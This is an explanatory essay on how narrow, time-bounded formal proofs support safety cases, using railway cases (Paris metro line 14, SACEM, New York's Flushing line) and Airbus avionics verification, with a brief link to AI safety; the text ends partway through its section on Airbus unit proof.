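# What narrow, time-bounded formal proofs can contribute to AI safety cases

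## What a formal guarantee says, and where it fits in a safety case

A formal proof is a mathematical demonstration that a model of a system has a stated property in every case the model allows. Computers usually check these proofs because most are long and tedious. Engineers have used them for decades on software in trains and aircraft, where a fault can kill people, and more recently on cloud servers and on programs that surround AI models. A safety case is a broader, structured argument, backed by evidence, that a whole system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting.

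Much of the interest in proofs for AI comes from the strength of the result. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda for the field, says that formal verification (producing such proofs) offers "a 100% guarantee given specified assumptions". It also says that existing methods could not provide strong assurance about the behaviour of frontier AI systems. The assumptions matter because a proof is about a mathematical object, while the harm people want to prevent happens in the physical world.

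### From a hazard to a machine

On a passenger train, one hazard is that someone falls out of a door while the train is moving. The corresponding property, a statement of what must always or never happen, is that the doors never open unless the train is standing still. The specification expresses this property in terms of signals that software can read and send, so the program must not send the release signal unless the speed reading is zero. The program is the text that a programmer wrote to meet the specification. The physical system is a particular train, with its controller, wiring, speed sensor and door motors. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, the software engineer Zac Hatfield-Dodds describes a similar series of steps from properties to reality and regards every step as a substantial difficulty for formal methods. A proof can help more with some steps than with others.

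Nobody can prove that a property captures every form of the hazard. The door property, for instance, does not cover a train that sets off with its doors already open. *Report 07/2024* (2024), by Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB), describes such a case at Styal station, near Manchester, in May 2023. A train left with five doors open and ran that way for about ten seconds, until a low-speed relay closed them. While trying to clear a brake fault, the driver had followed instructions from the control room to bypass the interlock that normally holds the brakes on until every door is closed and locked. The incident would not have violated the door property, because the doors had opened while the train stood at the platform.

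Proof can do more to connect the specification to the property. An engineer can write down how the surroundings behave (when the speed reading is zero, the train is at rest) and then prove that the specification, together with this description, yields the property. The description is still an idealisation. *What can we expect from program verification?* (Jackson, 2006) gives the example of a hotel lift, whose service depends on a reliable link between the motor switch and the movement of the car. The motor can burn out, the cable can snap and a floor sensor can stick, and no list of such failures is complete. A formal statement may also not mean the same as the requirement it came from. According to *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026), engineers can sometimes prove that the two match when the original requirement is itself formal. When it is a regulation in ordinary language, people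 must judge whether the formal version is faithful, and an official's approval does not prove that it is.

Proof is best suited to showing that a program meets its specification, because both are formal. Assurance is weaker below the program. A compiler translates source code into the binary that the processor runs, and a proof about the source code need not hold for the binary. The developers of seL4, an operating-system kernel (the core program that controls access to the hardware), extended their proof to the binary on some types of processor. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what they still take on trust, including correctly working hardware, about 340 lines of hand-written assembly code on ARM processors, and about 1,200 lines of code that start the kernel up. Engineers use the term "trusted base" for everything unproven that must be right for the proof to hold of the real system: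 hardware, compiler, proof checker, specification and interfaces.

The philosopher James Fetzer thought the gap between program and machine was fatal to formal verification. His *Program verification* (1988) held that algorithms are logical structures and so can be verified by deduction, whereas programs are causal models of those structures and cannot. Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, replies that this objection defeats only someone who wants to abandon testing altogether. Physicists also prove theorems about simplified models of the world, and their predictions are accurate enough to land people on the moon. Paulson is more convincing on whether proofs are useful, but Fetzer's distinction still matters because a guarantee about a machine always depends on how well the model fits it.

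### The door program and its proof

The usual notation for program proofs goes back to Hoare (1969), in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*. Hoare wrote P{Q}R to mean that if the statement P is true before program Q starts, then the statement R is true when Q finishes. P is the precondition and R the postcondition, and together they form the program's contract. For the train doors, let *speed* be a whole number that comes from the sensor, and let *request* be true when the crew has asked for the doors:

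```
if request and speed < 1
    then release := true
    else release := false
```

The precondition is that *speed* is not negative. The postcondition is that *release* is true exactly when *request* is true and *speed* is zero. The word "exactly" is needed because a program that never opened the doors would also satisfy a postcondition that only forbade opening them at speed. Altran Praxis' *SPARK Proof Manual* (2011), the handbook of a toolset for proving programs in the SPARK language, gives a similar example of a loosely worded sorting specification, which accepts 1, 2, 3 as a result of sorting 1, 2, 1.

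To turn the contract into something provable, a tool starts from the postcondition and works backwards through the code, replacing each variable with the value that the program assigns to it. Every path through the code yields a proof obligation, a small theorem that must hold if the program is to meet its contract. On the path where the doors open, the obligation is:

> If *speed* ≥ 0, *request* is true and *speed* < 1, then *request* is true and *speed* = 0.

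This holds because zero is the only whole number that is at least 0 and below 1. The obligation for the path where the doors stay shut is just as simple. Altran Praxis' tool typically generates at least one obligation for every statement in a program. Most are simple, so the work comes from how many there are and from the few that a machine cannot settle without help.

Without the precondition, the obligation is false. If the sensor reports −1 to signal a fault, the program opens the doors whatever the actual speed, because −1 is less than 1. The proof doesn't cover this case, so whoever writes the surrounding code has to show that the code never passes a negative number to the program.

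Nothing in the code or the contract connects *speed* with the motion of a train, either. The proof rests on an unproven assumption that the train is at rest when the reading is zero. A sensor that counts wheel turns can read zero while locked wheels slide along a wet rail. The program then opens the doors of a moving train, even though every obligation remains proven. Designers also have to decide what counts as stopped. *Railway applications*, an interface specification for train doors, makes door release depend on a crew command and a condition named "VeryLowSpeed".

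The door program has no loop, but most programs do, and a loop may run any number of times. A proof about a loop needs an invariant, a statement that is true when the loop starts and stays true after every pass. Hoare's example divides *x* by *y* by repeatedly subtracting *y* from a remainder *r* and adding one to a quotient *q*. The invariant is *x* = *r* + *y* × *q*. For 17 divided by 5, *r* and *q* go from 17 and 0 to 12 and 1, then 7 and 2, then 2 and 3, and *r* + *y* × *q* equals 17 each time. The reasoning is mathematical induction, so it covers every possible number of passes. It does not show that the loop ends, and with *y* = 0 the loop never does. Hoare therefore read P{Q}R as a statement about programs that finish, and termination needs a separate proof.

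### All inputs or some

Working from contracts in this way is called deductive proof. It is one of three families of technique that *Testing or Formal Verification* (Moy, Ledinot and colleagues, 2013) takes from DO-333, the aviation industry's guidance on formal methods. In model checking, a computer explores every state that a model can reach and, if a state violates the property, prints the sequence of events that leads there. *Examples of I&C design issues found with model checking* (Pakonen) shows one such sequence in control logic. So many measurements have failed at start-up that the logic falls back on a default value of zero. The measurements recover, but a control signal arrives at the same moment, so the logic stores the zero as its target and issues an unnecessary "close" command. The third family, abstract interpretation, follows ranges of values through a program instead of exact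 ones. It can cover every run without a hand-written contract, but it produces some warnings about errors that could never happen.

A tester would have to be lucky to try that sequence. Even a program with just two 32-bit inputs has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ input combinations, and testing them all at a billion a second would take more than 580 years. A tester also can't safely generalise from the cases tried, the way a motorist can after a short test drive. Paulson compares a computer system to a car that drives beautifully but might explode if exactly 26 leaves blew underneath it. A proof over all inputs covers such rare cases, provided the model includes the conditions that trigger them.

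Unlike proofs, tests run on the real machine, so they can expose a false assumption. Moy and colleagues point out that a proof may depend on assumptions such as the range of values from a sensor, and that engineers need to know, understand and justify every one. Paulson reports that seL4's developers still test the kernel's timing, the configurations their proofs leave out, and whether its interface is the one they intended.

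### Claim, argument and evidence

Safety engineers have a standard way to combine proofs and tests, called a safety case. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a safety case as claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a true-or-false statement about the system. Evidence can be a test report, field data or a proof. An argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to a claim, often by breaking a large claim into smaller ones.

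For the train, the top claim might be that its doors pose an acceptably low risk to passengers on a particular line. No proof supports that directly. The proof of the door program supports one sub-claim, and its assumptions turn into further sub-claims that need evidence from elsewhere:

| Sub-claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The program releases the doors only when the speed reading is zero | Formal proof |
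| A zero reading means that the train is at rest | Sensor tests, including on slippery rails |
| The program never receives a negative reading | Proof or review of the code that calls it |
| The controller runs the program as written | Checks on the compiler, tests on the hardware |
| The train cannot set off with its doors open | A separate argument about the interlock and the rules for bypassing it |

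If the engineers cannot support the second row, the proof in the first row is still valid but worth very little. Some assessors also try to quantify such arguments, which raises further difficulties.

NASA's Langley Research Center relied on an argument of this kind to fly drones carrying monitors, small programs that warned of dangerous changes of mode, such as a switch to autopilot without a GPS signal. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (Scott, Perez and colleagues, 2026) describes the evidence that the monitors were fit to fly. A tool called CopilotVerifier proved that the monitors' C code behaved the same way as the high-level descriptions from which another tool had generated it. Randomised tests and measurements supported the claim that the monitors used bounded time and memory, and further randomised tests supported the claim that they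 would not crash. The equivalence proof does not address whether a monitor watches for the right things, which Scott and colleagues call validation.

### Narrow and time-bounded

A proof is narrow when it covers few components and few properties, and the proven part has a small interface with the rest of the world. The door program is one component with one property, two inputs and one output. A small interface helps because each input can add an assumption, and because people can still read the specification. Jackson compares two road junctions. At a simple crossroads, anyone can check a rule that green never shows in both directions. When there are also pedestrian crossings, road sensors and neighbouring junctions, nobody can judge the signals without a description of the streets and the people in them. Some recent work on AI is narrow in this sense. For example, *Containment Verification*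 (2026) gives a proof about a wrapper, which is conventional software that decides which of an AI model's proposed actions take effect. The proof does not depend on trusting the model.

People also call guarantees "time-bounded", and they mean four different things by it:

- The system meets a deadline: the door controller answers every request within 50 milliseconds. Airbus uses formal tools to compute worst-case running times for this purpose, according to Moy and colleagues.
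- The system stays safe over a finite horizon: if the driver brakes now, the train keeps clear of the one ahead for the next 30 seconds.
- The guarantee holds for an operating interval: a controller that counts milliseconds in a 32-bit counter runs out of numbers after 49.7 days, so someone must restart it before then.
- The argument needs renewal after a period: the safety case for the doors lapses when the operator fits a new type of sensor, or when its certificate comes up for review.

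The need for renewal affects AI most. Lee and colleagues observe that in traditional engineering a safety justification largely holds until the next design change or certification cycle, whereas the supplier of an AI model may change it without telling the firms that build on it. The theorem remains valid after such a change, but its assumptions can stop being true of the system in use, and the proof file will not show this.

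A statement that software is "verified" conveys little by itself. Altran Praxis call the habit a "common, though risky, laxity", and Andronick, in *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?*, warns seL4's users that the word is overloaded. Readers can use such a statement if they also know exactly what the engineers proved, how much work it took, and what they left unverified. For the drone monitors, Scott and colleagues proved that two versions of a program do the same thing. Building their tool took just under a year, a modest effort for work of this kind, because they assembled it largely from existing parts. They left unverified the C compiler, the tool's models of the two programming languages, and the functions that act on a monitor's warning.

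## Driverless metros: Paris line 14 and the lines that followed

Line 14 of the Paris metro opened in October 1998 with driverless trains. Its builders had proven that the safety-critical software, on the trains and beside the track, met a formal specification. This became the best-known industrial use of formal proof. RATP, the public company that runs the Paris metro, had wanted a formal method because of its experience with an earlier system.

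### SACEM: proof added to finished code

That system was SACEM, which supervises train speeds on the RER A, a suburban line through central Paris. It was meant to cut the interval between trains from two and a half minutes to two without making travel less safe. Development began in 1977 and produced more than 60,000 lines of code. In *Formal development of software in railways safety critical systems* (1994), Dehbonei and Mejia, who worked for the manufacturer GEC-Alsthom (now Alstom), call it the first French signalling system in which software played a major role in safety.

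The engineers wrote this code first and proved it afterwards, using preconditions and postconditions in Hoare's style. Code can satisfy every postcondition and still be dangerous if the postconditions omit a hazard, so the certification authorities asked for a separate check of the postconditions. The team therefore wrote a formal specification of the existing software, with help from Jean-Raymond Abrial, who had initiated the Z notation for specifications and later devised the B method. Dehbonei and Mejia report that the specification yielded more adequate and more complete postconditions. Bonvoisin's *25 years of Formal Methods at RATP* reports that the exercise exposed about 20 unsafe scenarios, which the engineers corrected before SACEM entered service in 1989.

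RATP decided to use formal methods systematically from then on. It wanted line 14 to be fully automated so that trains could run closer together in tunnels that it could not cheaply enlarge. Lecomte (2009), in *Applying a Formal Method in Industry*, recalls that nobody considered any existing technique mature enough for the software. RATP spent several million euros turning an in-house Alsthom tool into Atelier B, a toolset that generates proof obligations, helps people prove them and translates the result into program code. In *Météor* (1999), the developers' account of the project, titled after the line's original name, Patrick Behm and colleagues report that preparing the tools and the method took four years.

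### From prose to Ada

Matra Transport International, later part of Siemens, developed the line 14 software for three kinds of computer. One computer controls the whole line, others each control a section of track, and every automatic train carries its own. A section computer works out a point that each train must not pass, and the train's computer must enforce that limit.

The B method starts from requirements in ordinary language. Engineers split the system specification into requirements for each computer, and a safety team works out which states could lead to an accident. In Dehbonei and Mejia's example, a train must apply its emergency brake whenever it exceeds the current speed limit.

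The next step is an abstract model, which consists of variables, operations that change them, and an invariant that must hold before and after every operation. For the brake, the invariant is:

```
current_speed > maximum_allowed_speed
    => emergency_brake = TRUE
```

An operation in this model can specify a result without specifying how to compute it. For example, an operation that receives a new speed reading *v* may set *current_speed* to *v* and give *emergency_brake* any value that satisfies the invariant. The tool then generates an obligation to prove that if the invariant held before the operation, it also holds afterwards. Suppose the modeller forgets the brake and updates only the speed. With a limit of 60, an old speed of 50 and the brake off, the invariant holds. A new reading of 70 breaks it, so nobody can prove the obligation, and the modeller finds the mistake by examining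 the failed proof.

Engineers then refine the abstract model into a concrete one, proving that it does only what the abstract model allows. They settle choices that the abstract model left open. For example, the abstract brake operation permits braking below the limit as well as above it, and the concrete one might brake only above it. They also replace mathematical objects with data structures that a computer can store. Dehbonei and Mejia describe a set that becomes a linked list, where adding an object to the set corresponds to inserting it in the list if it is not already there. If the list 5, 2 represents the set {2, 5}, adding 2 must leave the list unchanged, and adding 7 must produce a list that represents {2, 5, 7}. The refinement obligation covers every such list and every possible addition.

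Refinement ends in B0, a restricted form of B without sets or quantifiers (expressions such as "for all"). Dehbonei and Mejia's version also excluded pointers, dynamic memory allocation and floating-point numbers. The remaining language is close enough to ordinary programming that a tool can translate it into Ada, a language common in safety-critical work. Proof obligations cover neither this translation nor the first step, from prose to the abstract model. Between those two steps, engineers can prove each module separately as long as its interface does not change, which makes large projects manageable.

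### The result on line 14

Line 14's software had 1,150 components and about 115,000 lines of B, which generated 27,800 proof obligations, according to Boulanger and Gallardo (2000), in *Validation and verification of METEOR safety software*. Behm and colleagues report that a prover customised for the project settled 92% of the obligations automatically. People proved the other 2,254 interactively, by guiding the prover through the argument. Translation yielded 86,000 lines of Ada. (A figure of 150,000 lines, which also circulates, includes data about the track and the trains.)

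Behm and colleagues wrote that neither the later tests nor the first months of service had revealed a bug in the proven software. Lecomte reported in 2009 that the software was still at version 1.0 and that no bug had been detected. ClearSy's *Extension of Line 14 of the Paris Metro* (2024) credited the B method with more than 25 years of reliability and quoted an RATP manager who in 1998 had called the software "almost perfect the first time". However, ClearSy sells Atelier B and employs Lecomte, who also co-wrote the most recent survey, *A History of Formal Methods in Railways* (ter Beek, Fantechi and colleagues, 2026). The later sources therefore add little independent confirmation, and ClearSy's 2024 statement contains no record of defects or software changes.

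RATP had its own validation team, which worked separately from Matra and used different methods. It built 23 models of the software's functions and ran more than 5,000 tests on the line's control equipment, connected to a simulator of its surroundings. Boulanger and Gallardo report 400 criticisms of the specifications and 110 anomalies in the safety-critical software, spread over three versions of three applications. Matra corrected all the safety-critical anomalies before the final release.

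These numbers are hard to reconcile with the claim that testers found no bug after the proof. Some anomalies may have come from versions whose proofs were incomplete. Others may have come from code that exactly followed a faulty specification, which a developer need not count as a bug in the code. Boulanger and Gallardo do not classify the anomalies this way, so it is unclear whether these explanations account for them. The software used in passenger service had gone through a large independent test campaign as well as a proof, so its good record is evidence for the two together.

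### What the proof left out

The proof covered only the safety-critical software. A typical automatic train pilot has about 100,000 lines of B and another 110,000 lines of handwritten code for functions that are not critical (Lecomte, Deharbe and colleagues, 2020, *Applying a Formal Method in Industry*). Programmers also write by hand the interfaces through which the proven modules exchange data with the rest of the system. Dehbonei and Mejia's systems, for example, relied on a small conventional program that collected raw data from the hardware and started the proven software at regular intervals. Proofs made separate tests of each B module unnecessary, but engineers still had to check these interfaces by conventional means.

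No theorem connects the prose requirements with the abstract model. Line 14's developers relied on independent review to confirm that the two matched, and RATP's functional tests gave a further check. Lecomte warns that two or three lines of railway jargon can turn into a full page of mathematics, which only specialists can compare with the original. Mistakes do get through, as in one automatic metro pilot whose software was completely proven but could not stop a train at a platform because the specification was wrong.

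The line 14 software was generic, and separate tables described the track, the trains and constants such as the length of a computing cycle. The proof assumed that these tables had certain properties, but the data could be wrong. RATP checked the tables by running the data generation backwards and comparing the output with the original descriptions. This comparison alone exposed a great many errors. On later lines, engineers wrote the required properties as formal rules and used a tool to check the data against them. Lecomte and colleagues say that people had previously needed more than six months to check 100,000 items against 1,000 rules. The tool takes minutes once someone has written the rules.

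The prover was another possible source of error. Engineers speed up a prover by adding rules, and a false rule lets it accept a false obligation. For example, a rule might state that dividing a whole number by *b* and then multiplying by *b* always gives back the original number. In integer arithmetic, 7 divided by 2 is 3, and 3 times 2 is 6. According to Behm and colleagues, reviewers of the line 14 proof found faults in added rules but none in the code. RATP had outside experts examine Atelier B's prover and commissioned a second prover to check most of its rules. A committee proved the remaining rules by hand, and a third, very small prover checked the second one.

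The proofs did not cover translation, compilation or hardware. Matra used two separate translators from B to Ada. They were unlikely to make the same mistake, so a fault in one would show up as a difference between their results. To guard against errors in compilation and execution, Matra used the Vital Coded Processor, a technique from SACEM that attaches a check code to every value in the program.

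A simplified example shows how the coding works. The program stores each value *x* as 101 × *x* plus a signature specific to that variable. If *x* is 5 and its signature is 7, the stored number is 512. If *y* is 3 and its signature is 11, the stored number is 314. Their sum is 826, which leaves a remainder of 18 when divided by 101, the sum of the two signatures. The remainder does not depend on the values of *x* and *y*, so a separate tool can compute it from the program text before the train runs. If the processor flips a bit, reads the wrong variable, or subtracts because the compiler chose the wrong instruction, the remainder is almost certain to be wrong. A device outside the processor then withholds permission to proceed, and the train brakes. In this example, a random error has about one chance in 101 of going undetected, but real systems use a much larger number than 101. They also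 add a term that changes every cycle, which exposes values left over from earlier cycles.

The coding cannot detect a mistake in the program's logic, because the expected remainder comes from the same program text. The B proof addresses the logic but assumes that the processor executes the program correctly, so on line 14 each technique covered faults that the other could not.

### What the work cost

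Mentré (2014), in *Formal methods scalability, some real-world figures*, compares line 14 with the automatic shuttle at Roissy airport, near Paris, using numbers that Abrial published in 2006:

| | Line 14 | Roissy shuttle |
|---|---|---|
| End of project | 1998 | 2006 |
| Generated Ada code | 86,000 lines | 158,000 lines |
| Proof obligations | 27,800 | 43,610 |
| Share proven interactively | 8.1% | 3.3% |
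| Time for interactive proof | 7.1 person-months | 4.6 person-months |

People on both projects completed about 16 interactive proofs a day (assuming 20 working days a month). The saving at Roissy therefore came from better automation, which left fewer obligations for people to prove.

These person-months count only the time people spent guiding the prover. They leave out writing and refining the models, reviewing the requirements, and the four years of preparation before line 14. RATP's workload was also large. Lecomte recalls that RATP had almost more people checking the process and its documents than the contractor had engineers producing the software.

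Siemens' software for the Canarsie line in New York gives a better idea of how the effort divides. Its on-board safety software alone was larger than all the safety software of line 14. Mentré lists 28 person-months for formalising the requirements, 9 for refining the models down to Ada, 9 for interactive proof and 9 for functional tests. Interactive proof took less than a sixth of the 55 person-months, and more than half went into stating precisely what the software had to do. The total leaves out the hardware, the outside safety assessment and the tools inherited from earlier projects.

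Behm and colleagues claimed that line 14's software had cost no more than conventional development would have. After the Canarsie line project, Essamé and Dollé went further in *B in Large-Scale Projects* (2006), calling B cheaper over the whole process from specification to validation. Both claims come from the supplier. Essamé and Dollé based theirs on Siemens's experience, without a controlled comparison, and by then the company already had trained staff and a product to adapt. A firm without either would face costs closer to RATP's in the 1990s.

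Reuse helped the method spread within the industry. Siemens adapted the line 14 product for many other metros, including Paris line 4 (Leuschel, *Programming in B*, 2024), and Alstom's train-control product Urbalis 400, which also contains code generated from B, runs on around 100 lines. Outside railways the use of B for software has declined, which ter Beek and colleagues blame on the expertise it requires and the cost of proving every obligation. RATP chose model checking instead of B for its computerised interlockings, the systems that set switches and signals, because its signalling engineers found B's notation too foreign and no supplier used B for these products. Since 2010 it has also applied model checking to finished software from its suppliers. This is close to what the SACEM team did, but with automatic tools, and Bonvoisin says it has again revealed unexpected unsafe scenarios.

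### Proving the design: New York's Flushing line

Even a complete proof that the software meets its specification does not show that the specification keeps trains apart. The code of Urbalis 400, for instance, provably met its specification, but ter Beek and colleagues point out that this could not guarantee that the algorithms achieved the whole system's safety goals. Engineers can provide part of that guarantee with a proof about the system's design.

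New York City Transit commissioned such a proof for the Flushing line, where Thales was installing a new train-control system. Trains calculate their own positions and report them by radio, and trackside computers tell each train how far it may go. A human operator stays on board. Mentré (2014) explains in *Scalability of Formal Methods* that this was a different kind of project from Canarsie, where the B models had produced the Ada code. ClearSy worked on the Flushing proof from 2011 to 2013 without examining the program code. Its engineers proved that, under a list of assumptions, trains could not collide, derail over an unlocked switch or exceed their speed limits.

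*System level formal verification* (Sabatier and Burdy, 2013) outlines the argument that trains cannot collide. At every moment each train has a protection zone, a stretch of track that contains the whole train and no other obstacle, and on which every switch is locked. The zones never overlap, and each train can stay inside its own zone using only its brakes. Without this last condition, the definition would allow a train that stopped at the edge of its zone only because it hit the train in front. The proof is by induction. The zones are separate at the start, and every permitted change, such as extending a zone ahead of a train or releasing track behind it, keeps them separate.

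Sabatier and Burdy use a smaller example to show where assumptions come from. A signal guards a switch. When a controller cancels a train's route, the signal turns red, and the system must determine when it may unlock the switch. Suppose a train always stops within 300 metres and 40 seconds of its operator seeing a red signal, including reaction time. The signal is visible from 350 metres away. If a train is within 400 metres when the controller cancels the route, the system keeps the switch locked for another 60 seconds.

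- If the train is more than 350 metres away, its operator sees red in time and stops before the signal.
- If it is closer, it stops within 40 seconds, while the switch is still locked. It may stop before the signal, where it does no harm. If it stops beyond the signal, the track equipment detects it and keeps the switch locked.

The reasoning is easy, but it assumes that the equipment detects a train as soon as it passes the signal and that the operator can see the signal until then. In practice, the operator loses sight of the signal slightly earlier, and detection starts slightly later. A train can stop with its front in this gap, where the operator cannot see the red light and the system has not detected that the train has passed it. The proof remains correct, but engineers must place the equipment so that the gap is harmless, or deal with this case separately.

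For the whole line, ClearSy collected the assumptions in documents that it called a book of assumptions, written in plain English so that railway experts could challenge them:

| Subject | Examples of assumptions |
|---|---|
| Trains | The brakes deliver a guaranteed minimum force; no train is shorter than a stated length; two wheels that measure speed never slip together |
| Staff | An operator who restarts a failed train by hand drives by sight to the next signal |
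| Track | Slopes match the database; track circuits, which detect trains electrically, never report occupied track as free |
| Interlocking | No switch moves inside a locked zone; signals clear only into locked zones |
| Computers and radio | Software follows the specified algorithms within a guaranteed time; nobody forges messages |

Some assumptions looked obvious until the team had to write them down. One was that an axle without a motor can never turn faster than the train is moving. Sabatier and Burdy found a counterexample, in which the train slows sharply on slippery rails while the axle keeps spinning. Railway experts judged such cases unrealistic, so the assumption stayed, but as an explicit judgement that someone can revisit. Only during the formal proof did it emerge that the calculation of a train's braking distance could be wrong if the train rolled backwards slightly while its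 motors were still losing power. Nobody had checked whether the line's slopes were steep enough for this to happen, though they probably were not.

About half of ClearSy's effort went into finding the reasoning and agreeing on assumptions with Thales and New York City Transit. A third went into B models and their proofs, and the remaining sixth into documents and proofreading. A second New York project reused the models and took roughly half as much effort. The operator can also use the book of assumptions after the proof is finished. ClearSy's *System level formal (proof based) verification for the cbtc* explains that engineers can recheck each assumption before the system enters service and after any change.

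The proof does not replace estimates of how often equipment fails. Sabatier and Burdy cite a target of less than one head-on collision in a billion hours, or one in about 114,000 years, and each assumption should fail no more often than that. They add that years without an accident cannot demonstrate such a rate. On line 14, even fifty trains running day and night for 25 years would accumulate only about 11 million hours.

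### Platform doors in Paris

Train doors and platform doors can open onto an empty track if the controller misjudges where the train is. On Paris line 13, ClearSy had to control platform doors at three stations without connecting directly to the trains, because RATP could not modify the trains. *Formal Methods in Safety-Critical Railway Systems* (Lecomte, 2007) describes a controller that used infrared, laser and radar sensors to infer whether a train had arrived, stopped and opened its doors. ClearSy used B to analyse the requirements and rejected an earlier plan to use two independent image-recognition programs, judging image recognition too risky for such a short project.

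The team modelled the doors, the controller and the sensors together and proved that the design met its functional specification, including parts of the French underground regulations. The models had 3,500 lines and generated about 1,000 proof obligations. Atelier B proved 90% of them automatically, and the rest took two days of interactive work. The proof was small compared with the remaining paperwork, which included a 300-page safety case and 600 pages of development documents.

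All these proofs assumed that the sensors worked normally. A separate safety team estimated how often disturbances would occur and used a different mathematical model to work out whether the controller would still be safe enough. Some of the frequencies were estimated in advance, so the team checked them during an eight-month trial. If disturbances had been too common, ClearSy would have had to redesign the controller. The trial covered about 96,000 trains, and Lecomte reports that there were no faults and that the frequencies were in line with the safety case.

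The step from the model to the program was another weak point. The industrial controller accepted programs only through its own graphical editor, so an engineer translated the B model by hand, which Lecomte calls error-prone. The team therefore kept the conventional tests that automatic translation had made unnecessary on line 14, and wrote a guide for RATP to use when comparing the program with the model.

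ClearSy then built a related system for line 1, which RATP was converting to driverless operation. The system linked platform doors at 26 stations to 52 existing trains and kept train doors from opening on the wrong side. RATP planned to dismantle it once automatic trains had replaced the old ones, so its safety argument had to hold only while trains with drivers were running.

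## Airbus and Dassault: proofs in place of tests

Soon after line 14 opened, Airbus began using formal proof on aircraft software for a narrower purpose, to replace some of the tests that aviation authorities normally expect. Its programmers still wrote ordinary C code, whereas the metro's engineers had derived their programs from a formal specification with the B method.

### Certification under DO-178

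Manufacturers usually win approval for aircraft software by following a standard called DO-178. Version B appeared in 1992. Version C followed in December 2011, together with DO-333, the supplement on formal methods. The standard leaves manufacturers free to choose how they write software, but it sets objectives for every step between the requirements of the aircraft system and the program in the computer. There are four levels of detail:

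- High-level requirements cover the program as a whole, for example "the program is never in error state E1".
- Low-level requirements cover its parts, for example "function F computes these outputs from these inputs".
- Source code is what programmers write, or what a tool generates from diagrams.
- Executable code is the binary that the processor runs.

Each link between levels has a verification objective. The low-level requirements must comply with the high-level ones, the source code with the low-level ones, and the executable code with both sets of requirements. Engineers must also be able to trace each item to the level above, so that nothing gets lost or added. They meet these objectives through tests, repeatable analyses, and reviews, in which people read the documents and code. Tests were the only method DO-178B provided for executable code.

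This work accounts for more than half the cost of developing the software, according to *Formal Verification of Critical Aerospace Software* (Wiels, Delmas and colleagues, 2012). It also seems to have been effective. Moy and Ledinot reported in 2013 that no death since 1992 had been caused by a program failing to implement its requirements correctly, and that errors found in service tend to lie in the requirements. Proving that code meets its requirements could therefore do little to improve the safety record, and much of its appeal was that it might cost less than testing.

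A proof saves money only if it earns certification credit, which means that the authority accepts it as fulfilling a DO-178 objective and the manufacturer can drop the activity that would normally fulfil that objective. A proof that engineers use only to look for bugs earns no credit. The manufacturer must also qualify the proof tool. *Formal Verification of Avionics Software Products* (Souyris, Wiels and colleagues, 2009) describes how Airbus engineers did this by running the tool on representative cases and checking that it gave the expected answers. This was a lighter check than RATP's examination of Atelier B. The tool is part of the trusted base, and the evidence that it works consists largely of tests.

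### Four tools

Airbus uses different tools for different properties:

| Tool | What it establishes | What it analyses |
|---|---|---|
| Caveat | A function meets its contract | One C function at a time |
| Astrée | The program never makes a run-time error, such as dividing by zero or reading past the end of an array | A whole C program of up to 500,000 lines |
| aiT | A task never runs longer than a stated time | The binary, with a model of the processor |
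| Stackanalyzer | A task never needs more than a stated amount of stack memory | The binary |

Caveat works by deductive proof, so someone has to write a contract for every function. *Applying Formal Proof Techniques to Avionics Software* (Randimbivololona, Souyris and colleagues, 1999) describes early trials. One function computed ten on/off outputs from 32 inputs, and at least one output had to be on at all times. Caveat proved this for every combination of inputs, of which there would be about 4.3 billion even if each input could only be on or off. Caveat also proved all twenty clauses of the contract for a function that checked files before an on-board computer loaded them. One clause required the function to reject any file whose name was longer than 49 characters.

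The other three tools use abstract interpretation and need no contracts, because the property they check is the same for every program. Division by zero, for example, is always an error. This is one reason Astrée can analyze an entire program while Caveat takes one function at a time. Astrée's weakness is false alarms, but its developers tuned it to the kind of flight-control code that Airbus generates from diagrams, and it raises almost none on such code. Souyris and Delmas, in *Experimental Assessment of Astrée on Safety-Critical Avionics Software*, insist that engineers must still eliminate the few that remain.

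Stackanalyzer addresses a simpler danger, that a task will run out of stack, the memory it uses for function calls. Engineers fix the size of each task's stack when they build the program. A task that needs more will fail in flight, so they need an upper bound on how much stack each task can use.

### A deadline guarantee and its processor model

In flight control, timing matters as much as correct results. *Safety Considerations for WCET Evaluation Methods in Avionic Equipment* (Jean, Girbal and colleagues, 2015) explains that engineers must treat a single missed deadline at system level as a potentially catastrophic failure. Airbus's most critical programs run their tasks in an order designers fix in advance, so showing that a program meets its deadlines consists almost entirely of finding the longest time each task can take.

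Airbus used to rely on measurements, which give the running time only for the inputs tested. The time also depends on what the processor did just before, because processors keep recently used values in a cache, a small, fast memory. An analyser has to allow for every possible cache state.

Suppose a processor needs 50 cycles to read a value from main memory and 1 cycle to read it from the cache. A task begins with one of two branches. The left branch reads a value *x* from main memory, and the right branch does arithmetic for 10 cycles. After either branch, the task reads *x*. If it took the left branch, *x* is already in the cache, so the read adds 1 cycle and the whole task takes 51. If it took the right branch, *x* must come from main memory, so the read adds 50 cycles and the whole task takes 60, which is the true worst case.

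A simple analyser merges its information from the two branches where they meet. Since *x* may or may not be in the cache, the analyser allows 50 cycles for the last read. Adding this to the longer branch gives a bound of 100 cycles. The engineers can use that bound to prove that the task meets a deadline of 120 cycles, but they can't use it for a deadline of 80, even though the task would always finish in time. An overestimate is safe, but it wastes processor time.

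The figures of 1 and 50 cycles come from aiT's model of the particular processor and its memory controller. If a real read can take 150 cycles because another device is using the memory, the task can miss its 120-cycle deadline, and nothing in the calculation would show this. The guarantee therefore holds for one binary on one type of processor, as long as the model never underestimates how long the chip takes.

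*Computing the Worst Case Execution Time of an Avionics Program* (Souyris, Le Pavec and colleagues) describes applying aiT to two safety-critical Airbus programs. Other onboard software can tolerate an occasional delay, and Souyris (2010) notes that it has less need for a safe bound on execution time, which leaves room for other methods.

### Unit proof on the A380, A400M and A350

Airbus's name for its work with Caveat is unit proof, after the unit tests that it replaces. Airbus has used it for parts of the critical software on the A380 and A350 airliners and the A400M military transport. The process has three steps:

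1. During detailed design, an engineer writes the low-level requirements of each function as a formal contract, which includes the data that the function may use.
2. An engineer writes the function in C.
3. The proof tool compares the data that the code uses with the design and tries to prove that the code fulfils the contract. An engineer analyses whatever it cannot prove.

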